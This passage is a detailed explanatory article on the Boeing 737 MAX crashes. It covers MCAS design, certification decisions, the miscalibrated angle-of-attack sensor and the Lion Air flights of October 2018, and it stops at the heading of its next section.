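# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the attribution of the first crash to pilots

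## The aircraft, the two crashes and who investigated them

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet made by the American company Boeing. Airlines began flying it in May 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two flights. On both flights a faulty sensor set off new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew within days of the first crash that MCAS had played a part, and they planned to change it. They also maintained that trained pilots could handle the fault, and the fleet kept flying until the second crash.

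### An old airframe with new engines

The FAA first certified the 737 in December 1967. The MAX is the fourth generation of that design and succeeded the 737 Next Generation (NG). At the start of 2011, Boeing did not want to build it. Boeing's rival Airbus had just launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. That January, James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees he didn't think Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He said that customers had trouble seeing the point of such an aircraft, and that the right answer was probably an all-new small jet toward the end of the decade.

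That position lasted about half a year. The fullest account of the reversal is in the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which relies here on reporting by the New York Times. In the spring of 2011 the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, told the head of Boeing by telephone that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. On 20 July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s and 100 of the existing model. By the end of August Boeing had announced the re-engined 737, with commitments from five airlines for 496 of them.

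Revising the 737 promised to be cheaper and faster than designing a new aircraft. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the aviation consultancy Teal Group, estimated at the time that an all-new aircraft would cost around $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. Albaugh himself estimated that the all-new jet was most of a decade away, and Airbus was already taking orders. The larger 787 was also straining Boeing's finances, with production losses that Aboulafia put at more than $26 billion by January 2015. The MAX made money, as Boeing intended. When the FAA certified it in 2017, Boeing held more than 3,600 orders from 83 customers, and the credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each one it delivered.

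The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches. The aircraft became more likely to pitch up in certain flight conditions, which could lead to a stall, so Boeing added MCAS to counter this. In June 2012, Boeing gave the FAA a paper to settle the terms of certification. The paper listed 201 significant changes from the NG and briefly mentioned MCAS among the software changes.

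An old design also appealed to airlines because their pilots already knew how to fly it. The FAA sets "differences training" for pilots who move between versions of an aircraft, on five levels from A to E. At Level A, pilots only read printed material. Boeing proposed Level B for the MAX, which still requires no simulator. Simulator sessions cost money and take pilots off the roster, so an airline with many 737 crews could adopt the MAX far more cheaply without them.

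Boeing worked hard to keep MAX pilots from needing simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts this among the main principles of the MAX program, and Boeing's internal messages support that view. The company's chief technical pilot for the 737 talked at least one airline out of simulator training, and in December 2017 he wrote to a colleague about such efforts: "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$." The goal also gave Boeing a reason to make new systems look familiar. According to a June 2013 email, staff at an internal meeting planned to describe MCAS as part of an older 737 function to avoid both stricter certification and extra pilot training. Most pilots who flew the MAX before the first crash had never heard of MCAS.

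### How the crew controls the nose

In both crashes, the central problem was control of pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT, its Indonesian initials) investigated the first crash, and its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) plainly describes the systems involved.

The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift, but past a certain limit the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. The MAX has two AOA sensors, one on each side of the nose, each with a small vane that turns to line up with the airflow.

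The stick shaker warns pilots that the aircraft is close to a stall by shaking the control column. Each AOA sensor feeds the stall-warning computer on its own side, so a bad sensor on the left can shake the captain's column even when the wing is not close to stalling.

Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail. Holding a steady pull for minutes is tiring, so the whole horizontal tail surface, the stabilizer, also pivots. Its setting is called stabilizer trim, and a good setting holds the nose where the pilot wants it without steady force on the column. One electric motor moves the stabilizer through a range of about 17 degrees, on commands from switches on the pilots' control wheels or from automatic systems. Two large wheels, one on either side of the center console, turn whenever the stabilizer moves, and pilots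 can also turn them by hand.

Automatic trim is routine on a 737. One long-standing function trims the stabilizer without any pilot command, most often during takeoff and climb. A trim wheel that spins by itself shortly after takeoff is therefore not in itself an obvious sign that something is wrong.

If the stabilizer keeps moving when it shouldn't, pilots have the runaway stabilizer checklist, which ends with switching off electric trim using two cutout switches just behind the thrust levers. Setting either switch to CUTOUT removes power from the trim motor, so MCAS can no longer move the stabilizer. The pilots also lose their own electric trim and have to turn the trim wheels by hand for the rest of the flight. Boeing and the FAA based their position after the first crash on this checklist, arguing that crews already had a procedure that would stop MCAS, whether or not they knew the system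 existed.

### The two accidents

Lion Air 610 left Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 for a short domestic flight to Pangkal Pinang. The crew reported problems with flight control, altitude and airspeed to controllers before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. According to the flight recorder, the aircraft became airborne at 23:20:40 Universal Time, and the recording stopped about 11 minutes later, at 23:31:54. Many accounts say the flight lasted 13 minutes, including those of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Some also date the crash to 28 October, which was still the date in Universal Time. KNKT's times are preferable because it had the recorder.

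The crash killed all 189 people on board: two pilots, six flight attendants and 181 passengers. The aircraft's weight and balance sheet listed 188. An Indonesian diver also died during the recovery work.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019, in clear weather. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the crew told controllers of a "flight control problem" and that contact was lost shortly afterwards. The aircraft hit the ground at high speed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The left AOA sensor had sent false readings, as on the Lion Air flight. The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before the flight, whereas the Lion Air jet had shown faults for days.

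### Who could recommend and who could ground

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and other countries with a stake send representatives. Indonesia therefore led the first inquiry and Ethiopia the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an accident investigator independent of the FAA, took part because the aircraft was built in the United States.

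KNKT states at the front of its report that it investigates only to improve safety, not to assign blame or liability, and that using its reports for any other purpose may be misleading. People on every side of the argument over the MAX have since used the report to assign blame.

The investigators were not entirely independent of the interested parties. In December 2018, specialists examined a sensor from the Lion Air jet at the sensor maker's own facility, and Boeing and the FAA sent representatives alongside KNKT and the NTSB. This is normal practice, since the manufacturer knows the machine best. In Ethiopia, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau conducted the inquiry. The bureau is part of the transport ministry, and the government also owns all of Ethiopian Airlines. The bureau learned of the crash the same day, according to its preliminary report (Aircraft Accident Investigation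 Bureau, 2019), but did not publish its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), until almost four years later.

These three bodies could only make recommendations and could not ground an aircraft. KNKT addressed its recommendations to Boeing, the FAA, Lion Air and several others, and it was up to each of them to act.

Regulators had the power to ground the MAX. The FAA, which had certified the plane, could impose requirements on operators through an airworthiness directive or ban flights outright. Other countries' regulators could do the same for their own airlines and airspace, and after the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the United States did. Boeing could send airlines bulletins and advice, and an airline could choose to stop flying its own MAX jets.

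The FAA delegates part of its certification work to Boeing employees called "authorized representatives", who check Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considers this an inherent conflict of interest and documents several cases in which these employees did not pass safety concerns on to the FAA.

The committee's report, a main source for everything that follows, needs some care because the committee's Democratic staff, who served the majority at the time, wrote it. Over 18 months, they collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted about two dozen official interviews. The internal emails, test results and dates they print are good evidence regardless of who collected them. The verdicts, such as "grossly insufficient" for the FAA's certification review, are the staff's own. Boeing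 and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The staff do not really dispute this, but argue that the rules need repair if an aircraft can satisfy them and still crash twice in five months.

### Timeline

The events of October 2018 follow KNKT, and most of the other dates come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

- 8 March 2017: The FAA certifies the 737-8, the first model of the MAX family.
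- May 2017: Malindo Air, a Malaysian sister company of Lion Air, flies the first passengers on a MAX.
- Later in 2017: Boeing discovers that an alert for disagreement between the two AOA sensors does not work on most MAX aircraft. It judges the defect harmless and schedules the correction for 2020.
- 28 October 2018: A mechanic in Denpasar replaces the left AOA sensor on a Lion Air MAX. MCAS activates on the next flight, to Jakarta, and the crew lands safely.
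- 29 October 2018: The same aircraft crashes as Lion Air 610.
- 6 and 7 November 2018: Boeing issues a bulletin for MAX pilots, and the FAA follows with an emergency airworthiness directive. Neither document mentions MCAS by name.
- 10 November 2018: After questions from airlines, Boeing describes MCAS in a message to the operators of the MAX.
- December 2018: An FAA risk assessment estimates that, without a fix to MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.
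- 9 January 2019: The FAA office that oversees Boeing begins an internal review of how it certified MCAS.
- 1 March 2019: The FAA warns Boeing that Level A training may not be enough for the revised MCAS software.
- 10 March 2019: Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashes.
- 13 March 2019: The FAA grounds the 737 MAX.

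## How MCAS turned one faulty sensor into repeated dives

Boeing added MCAS to fix a handling problem that airline pilots would rarely, if ever, meet. Before the FAA certifies an airliner, test pilots fly a wind-up turn, a fast turn tightened until the wing reaches a high angle of attack. The rules require the control column to resist smoothly as the pilot pulls back. On the MAX, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, pilots felt that resistance weaken. Boeing's engineers considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling up, which made the column feel heavier.

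MCAS had to work against the pilot, so Boeing disabled a safeguard that would have stopped it. On every 737, pulling back on the column normally cuts off electric nose-down trim. Almost any pilot would pull back on feeling the nose drop, and this would also stop the trim. KNKT explains that Boeing changed the first officer's column switches so that this cutoff did not work while MCAS was active. The nose-down trim then continued however hard the pilot pulled.

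### From the vane to the stabilizer

Each AOA sensor contains two devices that separately measure the angle of its vane. One sends its measurement to the stall-warning computer, which sets off the stick shaker. The other sends its measurement to an air data unit, which uses it in calculating airspeed and altitude and passes it to the flight control computer on the same side. Each of the MAX's two flight control computers contains a copy of MCAS, but only the copy in the master computer is active. The left computer is the master when the aircraft powers up, and the role then alternates from flight to flight.

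On each flight, MCAS relied on one vane and did not compare it with the other. A faulty left vane could shake the captain's column on every flight, but it would make MCAS move the stabilizer only when the left computer was the master. MCAS activated on both of the Lion Air jet's last two flights, so the left computer must have been the master each time. The role did not pass to the right computer, possibly because someone switched the aircraft off overnight.

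The aircraft monitored its AOA sensors only for electrical faults. If it found one, the computers discarded the reading and displayed a warning. This check would not catch a sensor that reported the wrong angle while its circuits worked normally. On the Lion Air jet's last two flights, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, and KNKT found no sign in the flight recorder that the aircraft had registered a failed sensor.

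MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the AOA reading exceeded a threshold that varied with the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound). The flaps, panels that extend from the wing for takeoff and landing, were down on the runway, so MCAS did not activate there for either Lion Air crew, although the AOA reading was wrong from the start. On the accident flight, the first automatic nose-down command came a few seconds after the crew retracted the flaps.

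Once active, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, depending on the AOA and Mach number. In a real high-AOA maneuver, the nose would come down, the AOA would fall below a second threshold, and MCAS would move the stabilizer back to its starting position. With a sensor stuck on a high reading, the measured AOA stayed above that threshold, so MCAS did not move the stabilizer back.

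The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel. Using them also reset MCAS after five seconds, and if the AOA reading was still high, MCAS issued a new nose-down command. A stuck sensor ruled out the other way of resetting the system, so MCAS could activate again only after the pilot had used the switches. A tap on the switch would be enough to reset MCAS while undoing almost none of the trim it had applied. KNKT traces this behavior to the design assumption that pilots would always hold the switches until they had completely restored neutral trim.

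### How the mistrim grows

In the safety analysis that KNKT examined, MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). At that rate, 0.27 degrees a second, the full 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds.

Suppose MCAS runs for *m* seconds and the pilot then trims back for *p* seconds. If both move the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, the remaining nose-down error is 0.27 × (*m* − *p*) degrees. If the pilot trims for less time than MCAS ran, the next activation adds to this error.

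The cockpit scale measures trim in units of one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down. The Lion Air recorder shows that the crew's corrections brought the trim back above 5 units for most of the accident flight, and that the aircraft began its rapid descent when the trim was at about 1.5. The table therefore uses 5 units as a realistic starting point. It follows a pilot who lets each MCAS command run to completion and answers with six seconds of nose-up trim, which is a long time to hold a switch.

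| Cycle | Trim after MCAS (units) | Trim after six seconds of correction (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 2.36 |

Less than 50 seconds after the first MCAS command began, the third takes the trim below 1.5 units. Each correction brings the nose up but falls short by 0.88 degrees.

A pilot who reacts quickly can get into the same trouble. If he interrupts MCAS after four seconds every time but trims back for only two, the stabilizer moves a net 0.54 degrees nose-down in each 11-second cycle, which includes the five-second pause. After six cycles the trim is at 1.76 units, and the seventh command takes it below 1.5 a little over a minute after the start.

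These calculations understate the time the pilot needed, because they assume that he and MCAS trimmed at the same rate. The electric trim has a high rate for when the flaps are extended and a low rate for when they are up. MCAS used the high rate with the flaps up, while the pilot's switches gave him the low one. If the low rate were three quarters of the high one, for example, undoing a full MCAS command would take more than 12 seconds.

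KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands from MCAS, roughly one every 16 seconds, and at least 34 manual nose-up inputs in the approximately seven minutes after the Lion Air crew last retracted the flaps. For about six of those minutes, the crew's corrections kept bringing the trim back, as the design required. In the last minute, their corrections became shorter than the MCAS commands, and the trim fell to nearly zero.

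Pilots could not hold the nose up for long by pulling harder on the column, because the elevators are hinged to the larger stabilizer, which can overpower them when badly mistrimmed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a simulator test in which investigators found the column too heavy to move after two uncountered MCAS activations. The cutout switches would have ended the cycle at any point if the pilots had recognized what was happening and used them.

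### The 2016 redesign

MCAS was less powerful in Boeing's original design. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed and under a high G-force, the extra load that presses people into their seats in a tight turn. An ordinary climb after takeoff does not produce such a load, so a bad AOA reading alone should not have triggered the original version.

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so MCAS needed a larger movement to produce the same change in feel. Boeing raised the maximum from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which was enough to endanger the aircraft. It also let MCAS activate at normal G-forces, removing a condition that would have kept it from activating on a normal flight.

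Boeing had already built an MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, a military derivative of the Boeing 767. That version moves the stabilizer only once per activation and has limited power to push the nose down. It uses at least two AOA sensors, and the pilot can switch it off by pulling back on the column. After March 2016, the MAX version had none of these protections.

The leaders of the MAX program, including chief project engineer Michael Teal, approved the redesign at a meeting on 30 March 2016. After its staff interviewed Teal in 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

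How much the FAA knew about the change is in dispute. Boeing maintains that it told regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some other certification documents to describe the expansion. Both accounts can be true, because an FAA pilot can watch a system work properly in a test flight without learning what it does when its sensor is wrong. That information belonged in the safety documents. The FAA itself had planned to approve the safety analysis of the stabilizer system, but in December 2016 it handed that approval to Boeing.

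### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Engineers rate each way a system can fail as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, depending on how bad the result would be. A catastrophic failure would probably kill people on board and usually destroy the aircraft. The rating determines how much protection the system needs. Under FAA guidance quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the failure of a single part must not lead to a catastrophic result. The quoted text covers smaller aircraft, but the same principle applies to airliners. A single AOA sensor would have been very hard to defend if a false MCAS activation had been rated catastrophic.

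Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing rated MCAS malfunctions as less than hazardous. Boeing's engineers used the word "hazardous" internally for a runaway during a wind-up turn, so the lower rating presumably applied to ordinary flight. That rating affected later testing. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* summarizes KNKT's finding that Boeing did not go on to test the full 2.5 degrees of movement or repeated false activations in a flight simulator. The three-second, 0.81-degree case covered less than a third of the movement MCAS could command in one activation.

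The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed that a false activation would resemble an ordinary runaway stabilizer, and that the crew would recognize it and respond within about four seconds. Some accounts give three seconds, probably because they start the count when the pilot recognizes the fault. Boeing's figure came from FAA guidance, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support that guidance and noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents.

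An ordinary runaway is also much simpler. The trim wheel keeps turning in one direction and little else happens. A bad AOA sensor makes the captain's column shake, and because the aircraft uses AOA to work out airspeed and altitude, it also makes the two pilots' instruments disagree. One warning appears when their airspeed readings differ by more than 5 knots for five seconds, and another when their altitude readings differ by more than 200 feet for five seconds. Another light can come on when the system that adjusts column forces at high AOA has run for more than 30 seconds. MCAS then trims in bursts with pauses between them, and the trim wheel often turns by itself after takeoff anyway. Boeing never tested how pilots would react to all of this together, and the NTSB later criticized it for that.

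Boeing's own simulator sessions had shown that a pilot could react too slowly. On 1 November 2012, an engineer wrote to two test pilots about recent sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with help from the other crew member, recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure "hazardous" if pilots were trained on the system, or "catastrophic" because some would still react too slowly.

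One slow reaction, in a simulator during an extreme maneuver, is thin evidence about how airline pilots in general would perform. But it shows that four seconds was not a safe upper limit, since even a professional test pilot could take much longer. It also shows that Boeing's engineers knew the rating depended on pilots recognizing the fault in time, and that at least this engineer thought it also depended on pilots knowing about the system.

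Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing engineers repeated the finding from the 2012 sessions, in nearly identical words, in six versions of an internal document on MCAS. One version is dated 30 March 2016, the day of the redesign, and includes both the 2012 results and the requirements for a much stronger system. At least four of Boeing's authorized representatives prepared, approved or received these documents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the finding. No rule specifically required Boeing to share the documents, and it could not find a record of having done so.

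Boeing's engineers and test pilots also considered repeated false activations of MCAS and judged them "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation", as Boeing told the FAA in a December 2018 presentation. That judgment holds if the pilot fully restores the trim after every activation, since each cycle then starts from the same trim. It fails if the corrections are even slightly too short, because the shortfalls add up, as the table shows.

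### The questions engineers asked

People inside Boeing asked about both weaknesses, the single sensor and the repeated activations, before the FAA certified the aircraft. On 17 December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one AOA sensor or whether something checked the reading. The concern was reasonable because the sensors stick out of the fuselage near the nose. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged AOA sensors on US aircraft.

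The second weakness showed up in a test flight on 13 June 2016, when MCAS kept countering a Boeing test pilot's inputs as he tried to trim the aircraft at low speed. The same engineer saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended logging the problem in Boeing's tracking system. One of the test pilots did so.

On 15 June a colleague asked what would happen if the AOA reading was faulty. Another engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That may have been true of a sensor with an electrical fault, which the aircraft could detect and reject, but it was false for a sensor that worked electrically and gave the wrong angle.

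The other question, on 16 June, was whether the test pilot's trouble with the trim was a safety problem or only a certification problem. A colleague answered on 20 June that he did not think it was about safety, except that a pilot struggling against MCAS might gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of trim. This is quite close to what happened in the last minutes of Lion Air 610, more than two years later.

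Participants in a Boeing meeting on 22 June chose to raise the AOA threshold so that MCAS would not interfere with the pilot in that test, which they called an easy fix. They also discussed a false high AOA reading, and concluded that other systems such as the stick shaker would react to it too and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They saw no need for a redesign or more flight tests. The minutes do not mention that the other systems' reactions could make it harder for the crew to notice what MCAS was doing.

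Boeing later defended this decision to the committee, writing that a group of technical experts and pilots had considered the scenario and judged that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques. The defense is fair in that Boeing did not simply ignore its engineers. But the group relied on the same assumption about pilots that underlay the hazard rating, and the 2012 simulator sessions had already cast doubt on that assumption. Boeing's design requirements also stated that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive, a requirement MCAS could not meet when the AOA reading was false.

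### How MCAS came out of the manual

On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's leaders had approved the stronger MCAS, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA. He asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material, on the grounds that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." This had been a fair description of the original design. The FAA official who received the email did not know about the redesign and approved the request. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the tables that list the differences between the NG and the MAX for pilots.

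The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether Forkner knew about that morning's decision when he wrote the email. Boeing's statements to the FAA about MCAS later became the subject of a federal fraud case.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that Boeing wanted to give pilots the information they needed to fly the aircraft rather than educate them on the details of its systems. This reasoning has some merit, since pilots cannot learn every line of software on an airliner, and trivia in a manual makes the important parts harder to find. But cost was also a concern inside Boeing. A May 2013 entry in a company tracking database contains a complaint that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and its airlines money through changed manuals and training, and a recommendation to look into dropping the name MCAS.

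The team kept the name MCAS for internal use but planned to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, the 737's older automatic trim function. This was technically correct, and Boeing points out that its staff repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence from the FAA. The narrower complaint about what pilots knew does hold up. KNKT observed that a pilot who had never heard of MCAS and saw the trim wheel turn would probably take it for Speed Trim, which moves the stabilizer more slowly and which pilots had no reason to fear.

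Boeing had also dropped an MCAS light from the cockpit design. A design memo from November 2012 shows a panel with a light to indicate that MCAS had failed to activate, but Boeing decided that the existing light for Speed Trim failures would do. The MCAS light would not have come on in either crash, because MCAS did activate, but every MAX pilot would have known from seeing it on the panel that the system existed.

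### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to show the words AOA DISAGREE on both pilots' main displays in flight whenever the readings from its two AOA sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Boeing had introduced this alert on the NG in 2006, after customers asked for it, and made it standard on new aircraft. It intended to make the alert standard on the MAX too.

The software that Boeing received for the MAX displays instead tied the alert to the AOA indicator, a small gauge that airlines could buy as an option. Without the gauge, the alert never appeared. Boeing told KNKT that about 20 percent of airlines had chosen the gauge by the time of the Lion Air crash, which left roughly 80 percent, including Lion Air, without a working alert. The sensors differed by a steady 21 degrees on the aircraft's last two flights, so the pilots should have seen the alert on both.

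Boeing justified leaving the error until 2020 by saying that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude and engine thrust, and that the alert only supplied extra information. The only instruction in the AOA DISAGREE checklist was to be aware that airspeed and altitude readings might be wrong. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing safety board reviewed the question and reached the same conclusion, although the company brought the update forward. KNKT disagreed, concluding that the missing alert had contributed to the crew "being denied valid information about abnormal conditions", as Anchorage Daily News reported.

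Boeing was probably right that the alert alone would not have saved a crew in the air. Nothing in the manual connected AOA with the trim, so a pilot who saw the alert would have had no reason to expect the stabilizer to move. If the manual had described MCAS, the pilot could have worked out from the alert why the nose kept dropping. The alert also showed that the aircraft could easily compare the two sensors, as Boeing's corrected MCAS does.

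Mechanics had more to gain from an AOA DISAGREE message, which would have pointed them straight to the angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors. The maintenance procedure for disagreeing airspeeds lists six possible repairs in order of likelihood, and replacing the AOA sensor is fifth.

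## The sensor, the repairs and the two Lion Air flights

Mechanics worked on the Lion Air jet's left-side instrument systems five times in the three days before it crashed. They fixed the fault that pilots had first reported, but the sensor they installed to do so gave MCAS false readings. The aircraft was nearly new. The Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, lists it with 895 flying hours and 443 flights.

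### The first sensor

The trouble began with the jet's original left AOA sensor. The aircraft's fault memory recorded an out-of-range AOA signal on 9 October 2018. According to a maintenance log entry made on 26 October, after a flight from Tianjin, China, to Manado, Indonesia, amber flags had replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. These flags appear when the air data unit marks its output as invalid. KNKT found this fault in the flight recorder data for four of the six flights ending with the jet's arrival in Denpasar on 28 October.

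At first, mechanics ran self-tests, which passed, and erased the fault messages. On the night of 27 October a test in Manado failed, and the messages pointed to the AOA signal. Manado had no spare sensor, and the mechanic did not check the wiring because of rain and the risk of lightning. Resetting the circuit breakers made the test pass. The pilots, who had flown the jet in and were due to fly it out the next morning, said the problem kept returning and asked for more work on it. The mechanic suggested having that done in Denpasar. The captain's speed and altitude readings failed again once the engines were running, and the crew took off anyway, contrary to Lion Air's manual.

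Specialists who examined this sensor in December found an intermittent break in the wiring of one of its two angle-measuring devices. The device worked only above about 60°C. This explains why the flags appeared in the cold air at cruising altitude but not on two short, low flights to Lombok and back.

### The replacement from Florida

The mechanic in Denpasar decided to replace the sensor and ordered another from Batam Aero Technic, the company that maintained Lion Air's aircraft. The replacement arrived on the evening of 28 October. It was a used part that had flown on the right side of a Malindo Air 737-900ER, an earlier model. Mechanics had removed it in August 2017 because speed and altitude flags had appeared on the first officer's display. It went to Xtra Aerospace in Miramar, Florida, for repair. Xtra found that the vane had eroded, replaced the vane, recalibrated the sensor and approved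 it for service on 3 November 2017. The sensor then spent ten months in storage in Batam.

The sensor on the Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because of a switch on one of Xtra's test instruments. To calibrate the sensor, a technician clamps the vane at zero and turns each of the two measuring devices until the instrument displays 45 degrees. Xtra's instrument also had a "relative" mode, which subtracts whatever angle the instrument was reading when someone flipped the switch. If that angle was *b* degrees, a technician who adjusts the display to 45 leaves the device at 45 + *b*. Both devices end up wrong by the same amount, and the final checks look correct as long as the instrument stays in relative mode.

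In December 2018, investigators at Xtra deliberately produced a 25-degree error in this way, and the sensor still passed every test in the repair manual. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, repeated the demonstration in February 2019 and confirmed that the size of the error is essentially random. The manual named a different instrument, which had no relative mode, but allowed equivalents. Xtra's engineers had written a report declaring their instrument equivalent, and the local FAA office had accepted the report.

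This remains an inference, because no one recorded the position of the switch in 2017 and investigators identified no fragment of the sensor in the recovered wreckage. The FAA nevertheless revoked Xtra's repair certificate on 25 October 2019, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

The two sensors failed in different ways. The aircraft could detect the old sensor's electrical fault, so the captain knew he had lost his readings. The replacement gave him plausible but wrong figures and gave MCAS a wrong angle. Some accounts confuse the two faults. Bellamy (2019), for example, gives the 26 October flight from Tianjin the number LNI043, which belongs to the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta two days later.

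### The missing test

The maintenance manual requires mechanics to test an AOA sensor after installing it. Denpasar did not have the recommended test fixture, so the mechanic used the approved alternative, which is to move the vane fully up, to the center and fully down, and read the angle each time from the stall-warning computer. Batam Aero Technic required its mechanics to write these readings down. The Denpasar mechanic did not, but told investigators that the result had been satisfactory.

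The mechanic also gave investigators photographs as evidence. The photograph of the captain's display was supposed to have been taken after the replacement, but it showed a time before the new sensor had reached Denpasar. The photographs of the stall-warning computer came from a different aircraft.

On 15 November 2018, Boeing and the NTSB tried the alternative test on another MAX, using a sensor they had deliberately misaligned by about 33 degrees. With the vane centered, the computer displayed −31.9 degrees, far outside the manual's limit of 5 degrees either side of zero. With the vane fully down, it displayed an error message. KNKT concluded that the test could also have revealed a 21-degree error. It said only that it could not determine whether the mechanic's test had succeeded, though the natural inference is that the mechanic skipped the test or did it badly. FlightGlobal led its coverage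 of the sensor with KNKT's uncertainty.

### The flight of 28 October

The jet left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 10:20 p.m., almost three hours late, with 182 passengers. Before departure the mechanic told the captain about the flags and the new AOA sensor, and the captain mentioned the replacement in his briefing. A third pilot, a MAX-qualified first officer from the Lion Air group, was traveling in the cockpit's spare seat.

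The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. At about 400 feet, the captain noticed a warning that the two airspeeds disagreed. He held the nose at 15 degrees and kept takeoff thrust, then handed control to the first officer. A comparison with the standby instrument confirmed that the captain's display was wrong. With the first officer flying on good instruments, the crew had dealt with the false airspeed before they understood the trim problem.

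As the captain looked down for his checklists, the third pilot warned him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose, and the first officer replied that the column was heavy. At 10:25:46 the captain made an urgency call to air traffic control, citing instrument failure.

He then noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After the third such movement, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer and set the switches to CUTOUT. According to the flight recorder, the trim stopped moving at 10:28:08, more than two minutes after the urgency call. A few minutes later he turned electric trim back on, and the nose-down movement resumed almost immediately. He turned electric trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for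 the rest of the flight.

KNKT credits the captain with the decision to use the cutout switches and the third pilot with the warning about the dive. At the captain's request, the third pilot watched the flight path, listened to the radio, made sure the crew didn't skip any checklist items and worked out figures for the landing. He also raised the question of returning to Denpasar.

The captain chose to continue. He later explained that none of the three checklists he had used contained an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, that the aircraft was controllable and that the forecast was good. Boeing had records of 27 flights on 737s with stick-shaker activations between 2001 and 2018. Eighteen returned, three diverted, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination. Boeing could not determine what the crew of the other flight decided. KNKT called the decision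 to continue "highly unusual" because the crew had also recognized a runaway stabilizer.

### What the next crew could have known

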